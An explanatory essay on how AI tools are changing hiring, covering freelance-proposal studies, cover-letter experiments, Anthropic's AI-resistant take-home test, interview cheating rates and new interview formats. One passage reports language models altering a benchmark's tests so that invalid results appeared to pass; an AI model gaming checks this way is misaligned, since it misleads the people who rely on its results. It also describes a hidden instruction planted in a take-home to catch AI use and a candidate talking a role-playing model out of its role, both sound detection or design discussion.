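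The paper also reports that, across the whole market, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% after the launch (the match with the other 51% figure is a coincidence), and the link between tailoring and job offers fell by 79%. Workers had used the tool for only 17% of applications, but employers who can't tell which ones have reason to trust every well-tailored proposal a little less, including those that people wrote themselves.

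The 51% fall is probably somewhat larger than the actual loss of information. It measures the value of a fixed amount of word overlap, and overlap varied more after the launch, so the same amount made a proposal stand out less. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the effect of one extra point fell by about 65%, but the value of a one-standard-deviation improvement, which is the fairer comparison, fell by only 42%. The two studies also use the same platform and partly the same period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had studied different markets.

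The shift towards past work was slight. The platform ranks applicants mainly by their reviews, and the link between rank and callbacks strengthened by about 5%, while the link between rank and job offers did not change. The increase could mean that employers found reviews more trustworthy, or that they lost patience with proposals and started at the top of the list, which the platform sorts by rank. Cui, Dias and Ye also found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview or a finished project.

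Workers sent more than three quarters of the AI-written proposals within a minute of clicking the button. When the same worker spent 3.5 minutes longer than usual on one, the chance of a job offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, a large increase on the average of 0.6%. This seems to conflict with Galdin and Silbert's finding that extra time lowered the scores of AI-written proposals. Employers may have noticed improvements that the scoring missed. Or workers may have spent longer on jobs that already suited them, and Cui, Dias and Ye warn against concluding that the extra time caused the offers.

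Help with writing doesn't always make applications less informative to employers. Cui, Dias and Ye cite an earlier experiment on a similar platform, which tested a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar. Workers who had the tool were hired more often, and employers were no less satisfied with them. That makes sense if, as Galdin and Silbert found, employers learned much more from tailoring than from polish.

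### Better letters, but no more interviews

Research on salaried jobs found a different result. In *Labor market signals* (*Journal of Labor Economics*, 2026), Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues describe two experiments with cover letters. For the first, in spring 2024, they recruited 137 job-seeking students in their last semester at two Dutch universities. Each student had an hour to write a letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. About half could use the free GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT after a ten-minute guide to writing prompts. The researchers blocked AI tools for the rest. Two recruiters from the chosen company then graded each letter and CV without knowing that there were two groups.

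ChatGPT raised the overall grade of the letters by 0.22 standard deviations, and weak letters gained the most. But recruiters were not detectably more willing to interview the students who had used it. Their willingness depended mostly on how clear the letter was and how well the student explained their motivation, and ChatGPT did not clearly improve either. It cut language errors by more than a third but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. Most students asked it for help with the motivation section, but the clearest gains were in the opening and closing paragraphs.

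With only 137 students, the experiment can't rule out a benefit. The estimate is compatible with the odds of a higher interview rating falling modestly, more than doubling, or anything in between. The recruiters also only said how likely they were to invite each student, and they may be stricter or more generous when filling a real vacancy.

In the second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues asked 401 recruiters on Prolific to grade some of the same letters. The researchers told one group nothing about AI use. They told a second group that students had written some of the letters with ChatGPT, and these recruiters tried to identify which ones. They were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers told a third group which letters involved ChatGPT.

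Recruiters in the third group gave higher grades to good letters that they knew a student had written alone, and were more willing to interview those students. They did not mark down the ChatGPT letters. If employers could verify who wrote a letter, a good one might regain some of its value. But this finding rests on only four high-quality letters, two written with ChatGPT and two without, so quirks of those letters could explain part of it.

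The paper also models the effect on total output when the best companies compete for the best graduates and can't tell who used AI. In the model, hiring mistakes reduce output by up to 0.8%, and the loss is largest when about 80% of applicants use AI. If everyone uses it, the loss disappears, because companies can allow for AI's help and the best applicant still tends to send the best letter.

That last result depends on AI keeping letters in the same order of quality. It would not hold in the noisy-signal formula above, where the same amount of noise makes narrower gaps harder to detect. The Freelancer.com data give some reason to doubt that AI preserves the order, since the people who spent the least time on AI-written proposals tended to get the highest scores.

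### Why the results differ

On Freelancer.com, the AI writer seems to have increased applicants' callbacks, at least for a while, but in the Dutch experiment ChatGPT did not clearly increase interviews. The results most likely differ because of what applicants wrote without AI. Many freelancers had been sending generic proposals of about 90 words to employers with dozens of applicants, so even basic tailoring could get them noticed. The Dutch students spent up to an hour writing around 430 words to a company they had chosen. Their letters were already tailored, and ChatGPT couldn't supply a convincing reason for wanting the job.

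Recruiters' expectations may also have mattered. Freelancer.com's tool was new in April 2023, and the advantage it gave users faded within months, perhaps because employers learned to recognize its style. By 2024, recruiters in the second Dutch experiment assumed that 61% of applicants used AI.

AI's effect on applicants' chances doesn't show whether employers can still learn from applications. If everyone's letter improves, the letters can become less informative without anyone getting more interviews. Galdin and Silbert can address whether applications are still informative because they know how the hired workers' jobs turned out. Abbas Nejad and colleagues found that ChatGPT helped weak letters most, which would make letters less informative if weak letters come from weaker candidates. But they had no separate measure of how good the students would be at work, so they could not check whether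 recruiters chose worse people.

### From freelance jobs to salaried ones

Freelancer.com records almost everything an employer sees, which makes it a good place to study proposals, but it is an unusual labor market. The jobs in Galdin and Silbert's sample typically took hours or days, and a bad hire might waste $100 and a week. Most applicants came from outside the main English-speaking countries, so their proposals may partly have reflected how easily they wrote in English. Abbas Nejad and colleagues point out that fewer than 1% of American workers had online gig jobs in 2017.

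Freelancers set their own prices, which limits how far the simulation applies elsewhere. A company hiring a salaried engineer usually sets a pay range in advance, so weaker applicants have less room to undercut stronger ones. When cover letters stop being useful, the company may choose more or less at random among similar candidates, or give more weight to their past employers and universities. Able applicants could still lose out, but there is no reason to expect the same 19%.

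In other ways, salaried hiring could suffer more than freelance hiring. Freelance employers could fall back on reviews of past jobs, but Cui, Dias and Ye warn that first-time job seekers may have nothing comparable. A poor salaried hire also costs far more than a botched website.

None of these studies follows salaried programmers from their application to their performance in the job. The closest evidence on coding comes from small freelance jobs, while the closest on salaried hiring comes from students whose programming nobody tested. A software company that hires largely based on written applications is in roughly the same position as an employer on Freelancer.com. One that uses applications only to decide whom to test can make up for less informative letters by testing more people, if it can afford to and the test still works.

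## Can a coding test still tell candidates apart?

Anthropic has twice had to replace a hiring test because its Claude models became too good at it. The test is a take-home for performance engineers, who make software run faster on the specialized chips used for AI. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), by the test's designer, Tristan Hume, describes in unusual detail how a good test stopped working.

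### Four hours, then two

In November 2023 Hume asked for applicants on Twitter, and more promising people replied than the team could interview. He spent two weeks building a test to sort them. Candidates received a slow program and a simulated chip, and had four hours to make the program finish in as few clock cycles (steps of the chip) as possible. The chip could run several instructions at once and apply one instruction to many numbers, but only if the programmer arranged the work to allow this.

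Hume allowed AI tools because engineers use them at work, and he expected that a model couldn't completely solve a problem this long. He avoided anything that depended on a single insight and left room for more improvements than even strong candidates could make in the time allowed. This spread the scores out and reduced the role of luck.

Over the next year and a half about 1,000 people took the test, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its current performance team. The top scorer in the first batch soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, with little evidence of their skill besides a strong score. This is encouraging, but Hume gives no correlation between scores and later performance, and Anthropic doesn't know how the people it rejected would have done.

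By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the test could still pick out the best people. If a model outscores 55 of 100 candidates, those 55 can all submit its answer and get the same score, but the other 45 still score higher and can be ranked against each other. An employer who wants only the top ten can still identify them. But once the model reaches the passing score, anyone can pass by submitting its answer.

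Claude Opus 4 came close to that point, with a better solution than almost any human had managed in four hours. Hume found where the model began to struggle and made that the start of version 2. He added features to the chip and removed the part of the problem that Claude had already solved. He cut the limit to two hours because scheduling four was delaying hiring by weeks. Version 2 rewarded clever ideas more than debugging or volume of code, and it lasted several months.

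Claude Opus 4.5 passed version 2 in under an hour. It then stopped at an apparent limit on memory speed, where most humans also stop. After Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick that gets around the limit. By two hours, it had matched the best human score for that time, set by a candidate who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

The hint makes the model's result look slightly better than it was. But Hume then ran the model in software that gave it more computing power, and it beat the human record within two hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) makes a stronger claim, reporting a score "higher than any human candidate ever". According to a footnote, that score came from running several attempts and selecting among them. The model matched the best candidate in an ordinary session and moved ahead with the extra attempts.

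### Looking for a replacement

Some of Hume's colleagues wanted to ban AI from the test, but he thought a ban would be hard to enforce. He also reasoned that people still did essential work alongside the models, so there should be some way for them to stand out in a test that allowed AI.

Other colleagues suggested passing only candidates who substantially beat Claude working alone. In effect, that had worked with the previous model. The best candidate, steering Claude 4, reached about 1,790 cycles in two hours, while Claude Opus 4 alone reached only 2,164 after many hours. But candidates spend about half of the two hours reading the problem, and Opus 4.5 would be far ahead by the time they understood it. Hume feared that their best strategy would be to watch the model work. He does not report trying the proposal, so his concern remains a plausible guess.

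Hume first tried a harder problem from his own work, which involved rearranging data inside a chip without causing bottlenecks in its memory. Opus 4.5 avoided the rearrangement by restructuring the whole calculation, which Hume had not thought of doing. When he ruled out that approach, the model got stuck, but it solved the problem once he gave it longer to think. Hume blamed his choice of problem, since engineers working on many kinds of chip have struggled with it and the model therefore had plenty of training data to draw on.

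The next version therefore used problems that hardly anyone had written about. Hume took the idea from Zachtronics, which makes puzzle games where players program odd machines that support very few kinds of instruction. Candidates solve a series of similar puzzles, keeping each program as short as they can. They get no debugging tools and must decide whether to build some, which they can ask an AI model to do. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume gave it, and his colleagues confirmed that people could outperform it on the larger set.

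Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work, though their later performance in the job would be a stronger check. Hume regretted that the test no longer resembled real work, but wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have".

### What newer models have done

In January 2026 Anthropic released a version of the old test for anyone to try without a time limit, and invited people who got below 1,487 cycles to apply. Newer models soon did much better than that. In *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, published in March, Yi described giving the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and typing about five short sentences in all. The model passed the best human two-hour score in about two hours.

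Researchers then adopted the test as a benchmark for systems that search for better programs by trial and error. Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, had four Claude agents work in parallel and share notes. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, used one agent to revise how the search was run, and reached 1,138 cycles within 100 rounds. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, let an agent plan its own search using a database of everything it had tried. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the guide to a public leaderboard, lists results from simpler single runs.

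| Cycles | Reached by | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147,734 | Starting program, released version | – | Qu and colleagues |
| 18,532 | Starting program, two-hour version | – | Anthropic (2026) |
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | many hours | Hume |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5, about level with the best human in two hours | ordinary session | Hume |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours, extra computing power | Hume |
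| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | many more than 2 hours | Hume |
| 1,523 | GPT-5.4 | about 2 hours, one session | Yi |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | Hume |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours, improved setup | Hume |
| 1,103 | Four Claude Opus 4.6 agents | until progress stopped | Qu and colleagues |
| 999 | Claude Fable 5 | one 4-hour run | Paradigm |
| 960 | Claude Opus 5 | agent planning its own search | Farahbakhsh and colleagues |

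These scores may overstate how newer models would do on an unfamiliar problem, since later models could have learned from published solutions. In the notes to the released code, Anthropic also warned that none of the first day's entries below 1,300 cycles were valid, because in each case a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier. A candidate who submits such a result shows the employer that they did not check it.

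It is unclear whether models have overtaken the best human. Hume wrote in January that the fastest human solution, produced without a time limit, was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, but Anthropic has not disclosed its cycle count. In February, *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (sambhavg, 2026) reported a result of 1,218 cycles, well ahead of Opus 4.5.

The recruiting threshold was easier to reach. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, Tejo admits to having "no idea what is going on here" at first, but got to 1,474 cycles with help from a chatbot, using it partly as a teacher. An employer might well want someone who learns that way, but someone who learned nothing could get the same score.

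The puzzle test is harder to judge from outside Anthropic, because Hume reported results only for Opus 4.5 and the company does not seem to have published any for the stronger models it has released since.

### Short, hard and realistic

A take-home test has to be short enough that busy people will do it and close enough to the job to predict performance. Hume's first version met both requirements. Take-home tests now also have to be too hard for a model to finish, and the obvious ways of making them harder compromise the other requirements.

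An employer could allow more time, since Hume found that people kept their advantage over Opus 4.5 on long tasks. But models also improve with time, as the table shows, and long tests favor candidates with more free time. OpenAI tried something similar with Parameter Golf, an open machine-learning contest that it also used to look for talent. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes the contest as a useful way to find people with taste and persistence. The company also found that AI agents made it harder to review and score entries and to work out who deserved credit. Its staff had to reproduce every record themselves, which few employers could do for each vacancy.

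An employer could instead keep the test at two hours and set a more complicated problem. Candidates would then spend even more of the time reading while the model worked on the problem.

That leaves unfamiliar problems, which Hume chose, but they tend to be unlike the job. Most real work resembles something other engineers have already done and written about, so making a test more realistic also makes it easier for a model.

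The messiness of realistic tasks does not stop models from doing well on them, either. SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team, entered a 2026 contest for fast code on real Nvidia-type AI hardware with code that no human had written or edited. In one track, it placed first in the fully agent-driven category and second in the agent-assisted category. On Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark*, which includes tasks such as proving that a rewritten system still does everything the old one did, Claude Fable 5 scored 91 out of 100, against a reference score of 96 for a human senior engineer. The next best of the four AI runs scored only 63, so other models would have taken a little longer to approach the human score on a test like this.

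Automatic scoring makes the problem worse. Employers like tests that produce a number because they are quick and fair to mark, but an agent can use that number to improve over repeated attempts. Qu and colleagues' four agents made 596 scored attempts at Anthropic's problem, far more than a person could make in an afternoon.

According to Hume, performance engineers at Anthropic now spend their time on difficult debugging, system design, checking that systems work correctly and simplifying Claude's code. None of this work yields a simple score, and judging it takes either a long time or a lot of shared background. Some newer interview formats are meant to assess these skills through conversation.

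Most employers are probably worse off than Anthropic, because their tests are likely to be easier and they can't try them on a model before its release. Even at Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could finish a live interview question that Hume had designed in 2023 to resist AI. Anthropic still uses the question because its other live questions are no more resistant to AI.

### How many candidates use AI without saying so?

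A ban would let employers keep a short, realistic test if candidates obeyed it. Many do not, although the estimates are poor and most come from companies that sell tests or cheating detection.

The most widely quoted figure on interview cheating comes from Fabric, which runs automated job interviews. Vijayvergiya (2026), in *State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026*, reports that Fabric's software flagged 38.5% of candidates across 19,368 interviews, and 48% of those applying for technical roles. SHRM (2026), a professional body for human-resources staff, has repeated both numbers, but this does not independently confirm them.

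Fabric flags any candidate it gives more than a 40% chance of having cheated, so by its own estimate some flagged candidates are probably honest. Fabric says it detects 85% of cheating, but Vijayvergiya does not say how often it flags honest candidates, and any estimate of how many candidates cheated depends heavily on that rate. If it never flags honest candidates, about 45% of all candidates cheated. If it flags 20% of honest candidates, the estimate falls to about 28%, and if it flags 30%, to about 15%.

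Vijayvergiya adds that 61% of flagged candidates scored high enough to pass, and concludes that cheating works. That may be true, but the same article advises employers to be suspicious of perfect answers given without hesitation. If Fabric's software uses similar criteria, it will flag some candidates who answered well without cheating.

Other companies' numbers have similar problems. CodeSignal, which sells skills tests, flagged 16% of its supervised online assessments in 2024 and 35% in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *AI Hiring's Integrity Crisis* (2026). Those figures include plagiarism and people sitting tests for others, and better detection could explain part of the rise. The head of Woven, another testing company, gave an earlier estimate in *How GenAI is reshaping tech hiring*, an article in the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. Woven caught between 7% and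 25% of candidates using AI where the employer had banned it, the head said, and was almost certainly missing some.

Many interviewers suspect candidates of cheating with AI but often can't be sure. The Pragmatic Engineer published a survey of 63 interviewers in which 81% of those at large technology companies had suspected a candidate of doing so, and 31% had caught one. These figures count interviewers who had ever suspected or caught someone, so they don't measure what share of candidates cheat.

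The practice-interview company interviewing.io tested whether interviewers would notice cheating by telling candidates to use ChatGPT secretly in 32 interviews. No interviewer reported noticing. The company had not warned the interviewers. The interviews were also audio-only, so video interviews might have gone differently.

*Tech hiring* (Gergely, 2025) describes a small case with better evidence. Herval Freire, hiring for the startup maestro.dev, set a take-home test that allowed AI as long as candidates said where they had used it. He hid an instruction in the document that only an AI model was likely to follow. Of about 20 promising candidates, four finished the test, and all four submissions contained the feature the instruction asked for. Three of the four candidates had written that they used no AI. A larger company in the same article flagged five of 50 applicants as almost certainly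 using AI.

Together, these sources suggest that somewhere between a tenth and a half of candidates in remote technical hiring use AI without permission or without admitting it. Even a rate of 20% can make passing a test a much less reliable sign of skill. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are skilled and pass honestly, and 20 of the 80 unskilled candidates cheat. If 60% of the cheats pass, 12 of the 32 people who pass are unskilled, which is more than a third, and honest candidates who narrowly failed have lost out to them.

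### Were the old puzzles any good?

Perhaps employers have lost little, because the algorithm puzzles many of them set were already poor predictors. Freire argues that puzzles had long measured "how well people memorize stuff". In the practice interviews mentioned earlier, only about a fifth of people performed consistently, which also suggests that the puzzles were unreliable.

Inconsistent scores limit how well any test can predict performance. In the standard theory of testing, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its correlation with a repeat of the same test. If two puzzle interviews correlate at 0.3 (an invented figure), the correlation between either one and job performance cannot exceed about 0.55, and it could be much lower.

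But employers rarely rely on a single interview. If a candidate's good and bad days are independent, averaging four such interviews raises the upper limit from 0.55 to about 0.79. Averaging doesn't remove the error from hidden AI use if the candidate uses the same tool in all four interviews, because that error is the same every time.

Even a poor puzzle could screen out people who could not program at all. Freire asked one candidate to change the color of a button in the two-file program the candidate had submitted, and the candidate could not find the button. Another company in Gergely's article dismissed a senior data engineer after about two weeks. The engineer had lied about their experience and admitted using three AI tools to pass the interview. These are only two cases, but a puzzle in a room without a computer would probably have caught both people.

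The criticism of puzzles also doesn't apply well to Anthropic's first take-home, which resembled the job and seems to have picked good engineers. Anthropic replaced it with a set of puzzles. Candidates can't memorize the answers, so Freire's objection doesn't apply, but the puzzles are less like the job. Anthropic will have to track the performance of the people it hires with them to learn whether they predict it as well as the old test did.

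## What are employers using instead of the old coding interview?

Most employers still ask candidates to write code, but many have changed the conditions. Some supervise candidates more closely to keep AI out, while others give them an AI tool and watch how they use it. A few rely more on longer assessments, such as a week of paid work. Many of the new formats are still trials, and employers know little about which ones help them identify good engineers.

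### Keeping AI out

The trading firm Jane Street forbids language models in most interview rounds, although most of its engineers use them every day, according to its November 2026 post *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*. In a typical round, a candidate works through a programming problem aloud with one or two interviewers, who want to see how the person solves problems, structures the work, communicates and collaborates.

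In the summer of 2026 the firm began trying different interview rounds with some campus candidates. These involve less coding and focus on designing software, checking the quality and purpose of code, and using a language model to write it. Matthew Saffer, the engineer who wrote the post, keeps the details vague because the formats are still changing. He says candidates don't need a polished way of working with AI agents, because the firm wants people with good instincts for building software and can judge those instincts without a language model.

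That reasoning works if people who build good software alone also build good software with AI. The experiment with 100 students described earlier found only a modest link between achievement in computer science and how well students built with AI, so a firm that tests only unaided work will miss some people who are unusually good at directing a model.

A ban on AI also needs effective supervision, which an ordinary video call doesn't provide. Gergely explains that the data engineer who lost their job after two weeks had passed the remote interview using ChatGPT's voice mode on a phone near the camera, a search engine for interview answers, and a program that stays invisible during screen sharing. Herval Freire, the manager who hid an instruction in his take-home test, had by then done about 20 live coding interviews in which he thought every candidate was cheating. He started asking candidates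 he suspected about their hobbies. People who had just talked fluently about a textbook data structure froze and searched their screens for an answer.

The data engineer's employer, a fully remote company of about 1,000 people, was therefore considering an in-person final round. It expected to spend $1,500 to $2,000 per candidate on travel and accommodation. Inviting four finalists per vacancy would cost $6,000 to $8,000, which is small next to a senior engineer's salary. But the cost would give the company a reason to prefer nearby candidates, and people who can't travel would drop out. Parents who struggled to find time for a long take-home test may find the trip just as hard.

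Many employers seem to have accepted drawbacks like these. ZipRecruiter, a jobs site that sells recruitment services, surveyed 1,500 employers in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026), 62.5% of those in the information sector required a formal skills test as part of the initial application. Around 70% had moved such tests to proctored or in-person sessions to keep AI out. Proctoring can be done remotely with a webcam and monitoring software, so the survey doesn't show how many candidates are now tested in person.

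### Watching candidates use AI

In 2025, Canva, which makes design software, began expecting candidates for frontend and backend jobs to use AI in interviews. Its previous Computer Science Fundamentals round had asked candidates to write algorithms themselves, but when the company tried the questions on AI tools, it got correct, well-documented solutions in seconds. Newton's *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist* describes the new interview. A candidate who might once have programmed Conway's Game of Life, a grid simulation with a few fixed rules, might now have to build a system to control takeoffs and landings at a busy airport. The request doesn't specify details such as how many runways there are or which plane goes first in an emergency, so the candidate has to ask questions and make decisions.

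Candidates do badly in Canva's interviews if they show off their prompting, race to add features or leave everything to the model, according to Hörnlund (2025) in *AI Interview Success*. Hörnlund also advises them to answer an interviewer's question with their own view before they consult the AI.

Other companies have planned similar rounds. *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2026) reports Google's plan, based on an internal document seen by Business Insider. *AI-Native Hiring Working Group* sets out an April 2026 proposal at GitLab, a code-hosting company. *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration* (Demir, 2026) mentions a session at the delivery company DoorDash.

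| Company | What the candidate does | What interviewers score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canva | Builds a loosely described product with their own AI tools | Problem-solving, understanding of the code, control of the AI | Replaced the algorithms round in 2025 |
| Google | Finds bugs in existing code and improves it, with Gemini | Prompting, checking the output, debugging | Pilot for junior and mid-level jobs on some US teams, planned for the second half of 2026 |
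| GitLab | Reviews a code change in writing, then spends an hour building something new and an hour extending existing code, with the company's AI | Design judgment, clear instructions, testing, written communication | Proposed in April 2026 |
| DoorDash | Works on an engineering task with AI for 60 minutes | Checking, debugging, judgment | Part of a redesign |

Meta replaced one of its two onsite coding rounds with a version that allows an AI assistant, as the software developer Laurie Voss notes in *A proposal* (2026). According to 404 Media's *Meta is going to let job candidates use AI during coding tests*, the company also asked employees to volunteer for mock interviews in the new format.

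Google's plan appears to share a weakness with GitLab's existing interview, which asks candidates to find and fix problems in a code sample. GitLab's working group estimates that AI assistants can now find 90% to 99% of the common problems. A candidate at Google could likewise ask Gemini for the bugs and read out the list. The interviewer would then have to judge the candidate by how they check the list and decide what to fix.

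Candidates may submit a working solution without understanding it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (2026), an interviewer recalls asking a candidate what the first line of a correct solution did, and the candidate admitted having no idea. Around 20% of the people interviewed in this format could not explain how their solutions worked. This is one interviewer's estimate, but it suggests that a simple follow-up question can reveal whether a candidate understands the code. Demir recommends changing a requirement partway through and asking the candidate to adapt the solution and explain the consequences. Both questions are much harder for candidates who haven't followed what the model did.

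"Judgment" and "ownership" are harder to score in these rounds than whether a program runs. A fluent speaker may seem to show more ownership than a quieter candidate who understands the code better. Interviewers can limit this by asking everyone the same follow-up questions and deciding beforehand what a good answer contains.

The choice of tool affects fairness too. Canva lets candidates bring their own, as do the e-commerce company Shopify and the payroll company Rippling, according to Shibu. This lets employers see how candidates normally work, but gives an advantage to those who pay for the best model. GitLab proposes giving every candidate temporary access to the same assistant. Candidates who already use that assistant would still have an advantage over those who had never seen it, but it should be smaller than the advantage of an expensive agent over a free chatbot.

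Newton writes that candidates with little experience of AI often struggled because they lacked the judgment to guide it. They may have needed only a few weeks with the tools, in which case Canva was rejecting people for lacking a skill they could soon learn. The company now tells candidates in advance that they will need to use AI and recommends that they practise.

Employers will also need to replace the tasks regularly. Newton wrote in 2025 that problems like the airport system couldn't be solved with a single prompt, but that the format might need refining within six months. A current agent can probably build a respectable first version from a one-sentence prompt. The interview can still be useful, but more of the score has to come from the conversation.

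### Evidence that takes longer to gather

Interviewers can ask about a candidate's past work instead of setting a new task. Jane Street does this with experienced candidates. Google plans to add a technical discussion of past work to its "Googleyness and Leadership" round, which has long centered on behavioral questions. The interviewer tries to find out how the candidate made real engineering decisions, including what they considered and rejected.

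Detailed follow-up questions are hard to prepare for, even though candidates can claim credit for a team's work and rehearse with a model. The dismissed data engineer claimed two years' experience with Airflow, a tool for scheduling data tasks, but had no coherent answer when their manager asked them to keep their hands visible on camera and say what they thought of the team's Airflow setup. Asking the same question under the same conditions in the interview might have saved everyone two weeks. The interviewer needs to know the technology well enough to recognize a vague answer.

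A paid trial week shows more because the candidate joins the team, works on real tasks and has to deal with colleagues and unfamiliar code. Gergely reports that fully remote companies with such trials seemed unaffected by the problems AI had caused other employers. At a salary of $156,000, a week's pay is $3,000, so trying four finalists would cost $12,000, not counting their colleagues' time, compared with $6,000 to $8,000 to bring them in for interviews. Candidates with a job would have to use a week's holiday, and some employment contracts forbid outside work.

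Freire doubts that even this is long enough. He argues that someone could produce passable code with AI for a week or a month and then hit a problem the AI can't fix. A probation period gives an employer more time to notice this, but it moves much of the risk to the new employee, who may have left a secure job for one that ends after three months.

Internships are a longer trial with less risk of that kind. Shopify has expanded its program from about 100 interns a year to over 1,000, and the internet company Cloudflare set a goal of 1,111 for 2026. *A proposal* includes both figures, but Voss objects that startups lack the money and enough experienced staff to supervise interns. Companies that have both still need a way to choose interns.

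Referrals cost much less. The director of engineering at the data engineer's company found that four out of five recent hires had come with a warm referral from an employee. The company now plans to rely on referrals more, and may let referred candidates skip the in-person round. A referral can be informative because the employee's own reputation suffers if the new colleague does badly. But the director's figure doesn't show whether referrals work. To learn that, the company would have to compare how referred and other hires performed. Even if referrals do work, able people who know nobody at the company are at a disadvantage.

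Freire's best leads were two people who had each sent him a short LinkedIn message about why they wanted the job and would suit it. A language model can write such messages too, so if more applicants learn that they work, they will probably lose their value, just as tailored proposals did on Freelancer.com.

### One team at Anthropic

Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, stopped giving coding interviews in October 2026. In *Hunger beats tenure* (2026), he calls the old interview a "weak but useful predictor" of success on his teams. He used to set small challenges in real code, such as a task in the web library React. Now that Claude is better at these, he sees no more point in them than in a quiz on assembly, which few programmers still write by hand. He has also seen relatively new engineers achieve more with AI than colleagues who are probably better coders.

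Rieseberg's change applies only to his team. Anthropic still asks applicants not to use Claude in live interviews and take-home tests unless told otherwise, and its performance engineering team uses the puzzles Hume designed. TechSpot reports that Rieseberg hasn't settled on a replacement. For now he looks through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking, and he has asked other managers for better ideas. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, replied that she would rather watch candidates work with coding agents, because she learns more about their coding skills that way.

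Rieseberg advises junior engineers to build a prototype over a weekend, but he warns them against cramming too much into it and hiding three excellent ideas among 20 bad ones. He seems to care about what a person chose to build and leave out, which takes judgment even now that AI has made prototypes so easy to build. A portfolio alone can't show whose judgment it was, because someone can copy a clever idea, or ask a model for fifty and pick one that a friend likes. A manager would still have to ask why the person built it and what they would change.

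In *A proposal*, Voss is skeptical of hiring for qualities like "hunger" and "taste", arguing that nobody can define them and that "hunger" sounds like a code word for youth, which employers may not legally hire for. Rieseberg uses "hunger" in advice to engineers who lack status, but does not list it among the things he looks for in a portfolio. The objection to "taste" is harder to answer, because two managers could look at the same prototype and disagree about whether it shows taste.

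### A simulated customer

In Voss's alternative, each candidate gets two language models. One plays a customer with a problem, and the other builds whatever the candidate asks for. The candidate has to work out what the customer needs, which may differ from what the customer asks for.

Suppose the customer asks for a button that exports every sale to a spreadsheet. A candidate who passes this request on to the second model will have a working button in minutes. A better candidate asks what the spreadsheet is for, learns that the customer adds up the week's sales every Friday and emails the total to their boss, and builds software that sends that email automatically. With only the export button, the customer would still have to add up the sales and send the email by hand.

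Voss wants the interview to test what he calls product sense, the ability to find the real problem in a mass of unstructured information, question the request and notice constraints nobody mentions. He also wants to see whether candidates can hold a whole system in their heads and spot what is wrong with it. The interview would take a couple of hours, making it far cheaper than an internship, and every candidate would face the same customer.

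Candidates might not all face quite the same customer, because a language model can respond differently to small changes in wording. A casual question might reveal the Friday email to one candidate but, worded slightly differently, not to another. A candidate might also persuade the model to drop its role and list the hidden requirements. An employer could reduce both problems by deciding in advance which facts the customer reveals in response to which kinds of question, and by having people score the transcript. Voss calls the plan "my best idea so far", and an employer would need to test it on people whose ability it already knows.

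### Which methods predict performance?

Personnel psychologists judge a hiring method mainly by its predictive validity, the correlation between scores at hiring and later job performance. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed decades of this research and concluded that the usual methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than the field had thought. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, reports that structured interviews may be the strongest predictor. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers mark the answers against the same standard.

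Voss cites validity estimates from the paper of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, an employer who picks the higher-scoring of two random candidates gets the better performer about 64% of the time with structured interviews and 56% with unstructured ones, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Employers who use unstructured interviews therefore do only slightly better than chance, and even those who use structured interviews often pick the wrong person.

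If structured interviews do rank first, they rank above even work samples, which are tests made of tasks from the job. This matters because much of the case for AI-assisted rounds is that they resemble the job. Resemblance may help, but an employer who sets a realistic task and judges it by general impression could do worse than one who asks every candidate the same well-chosen questions.

Psychologists dispute the exact figures because employers can only observe the performance of people they hire. Those people usually scored well, so their scores vary less than applicants' scores do, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance. Researchers often correct for this. Suppose a test correlates at 0.30 with performance among a company's staff. If applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much as the staff's, the standard correction raises the correlation to 0.43. If they vary only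 1.1 times as much, the correlation rises to 0.33.

Sackett and colleagues argued that past researchers had corrected too much. Many studies tested existing staff, and they believed staff scores usually vary nearly as much as applicants' do, so they advised against any correction without good data on the difference. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged that reasoning in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. Other critics objected that the new estimates don't account for job complexity and so understate the value of general mental ability tests. The dispute matters less to an employer choosing between a structured interview and a chat, because the same correction would raise both figures and leave their order unchanged.

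Rieseberg's argument also relies only on people who were hired. He says his most effective engineers succeed regardless of how good they are at coding tests, but most of them presumably passed such a test to get the job. The test may still keep out people who can't program at all, even if small differences in scores predict nothing among people who program reasonably well. He may be right that the job has changed, but he can't tell from his current team whom the test was excluding.

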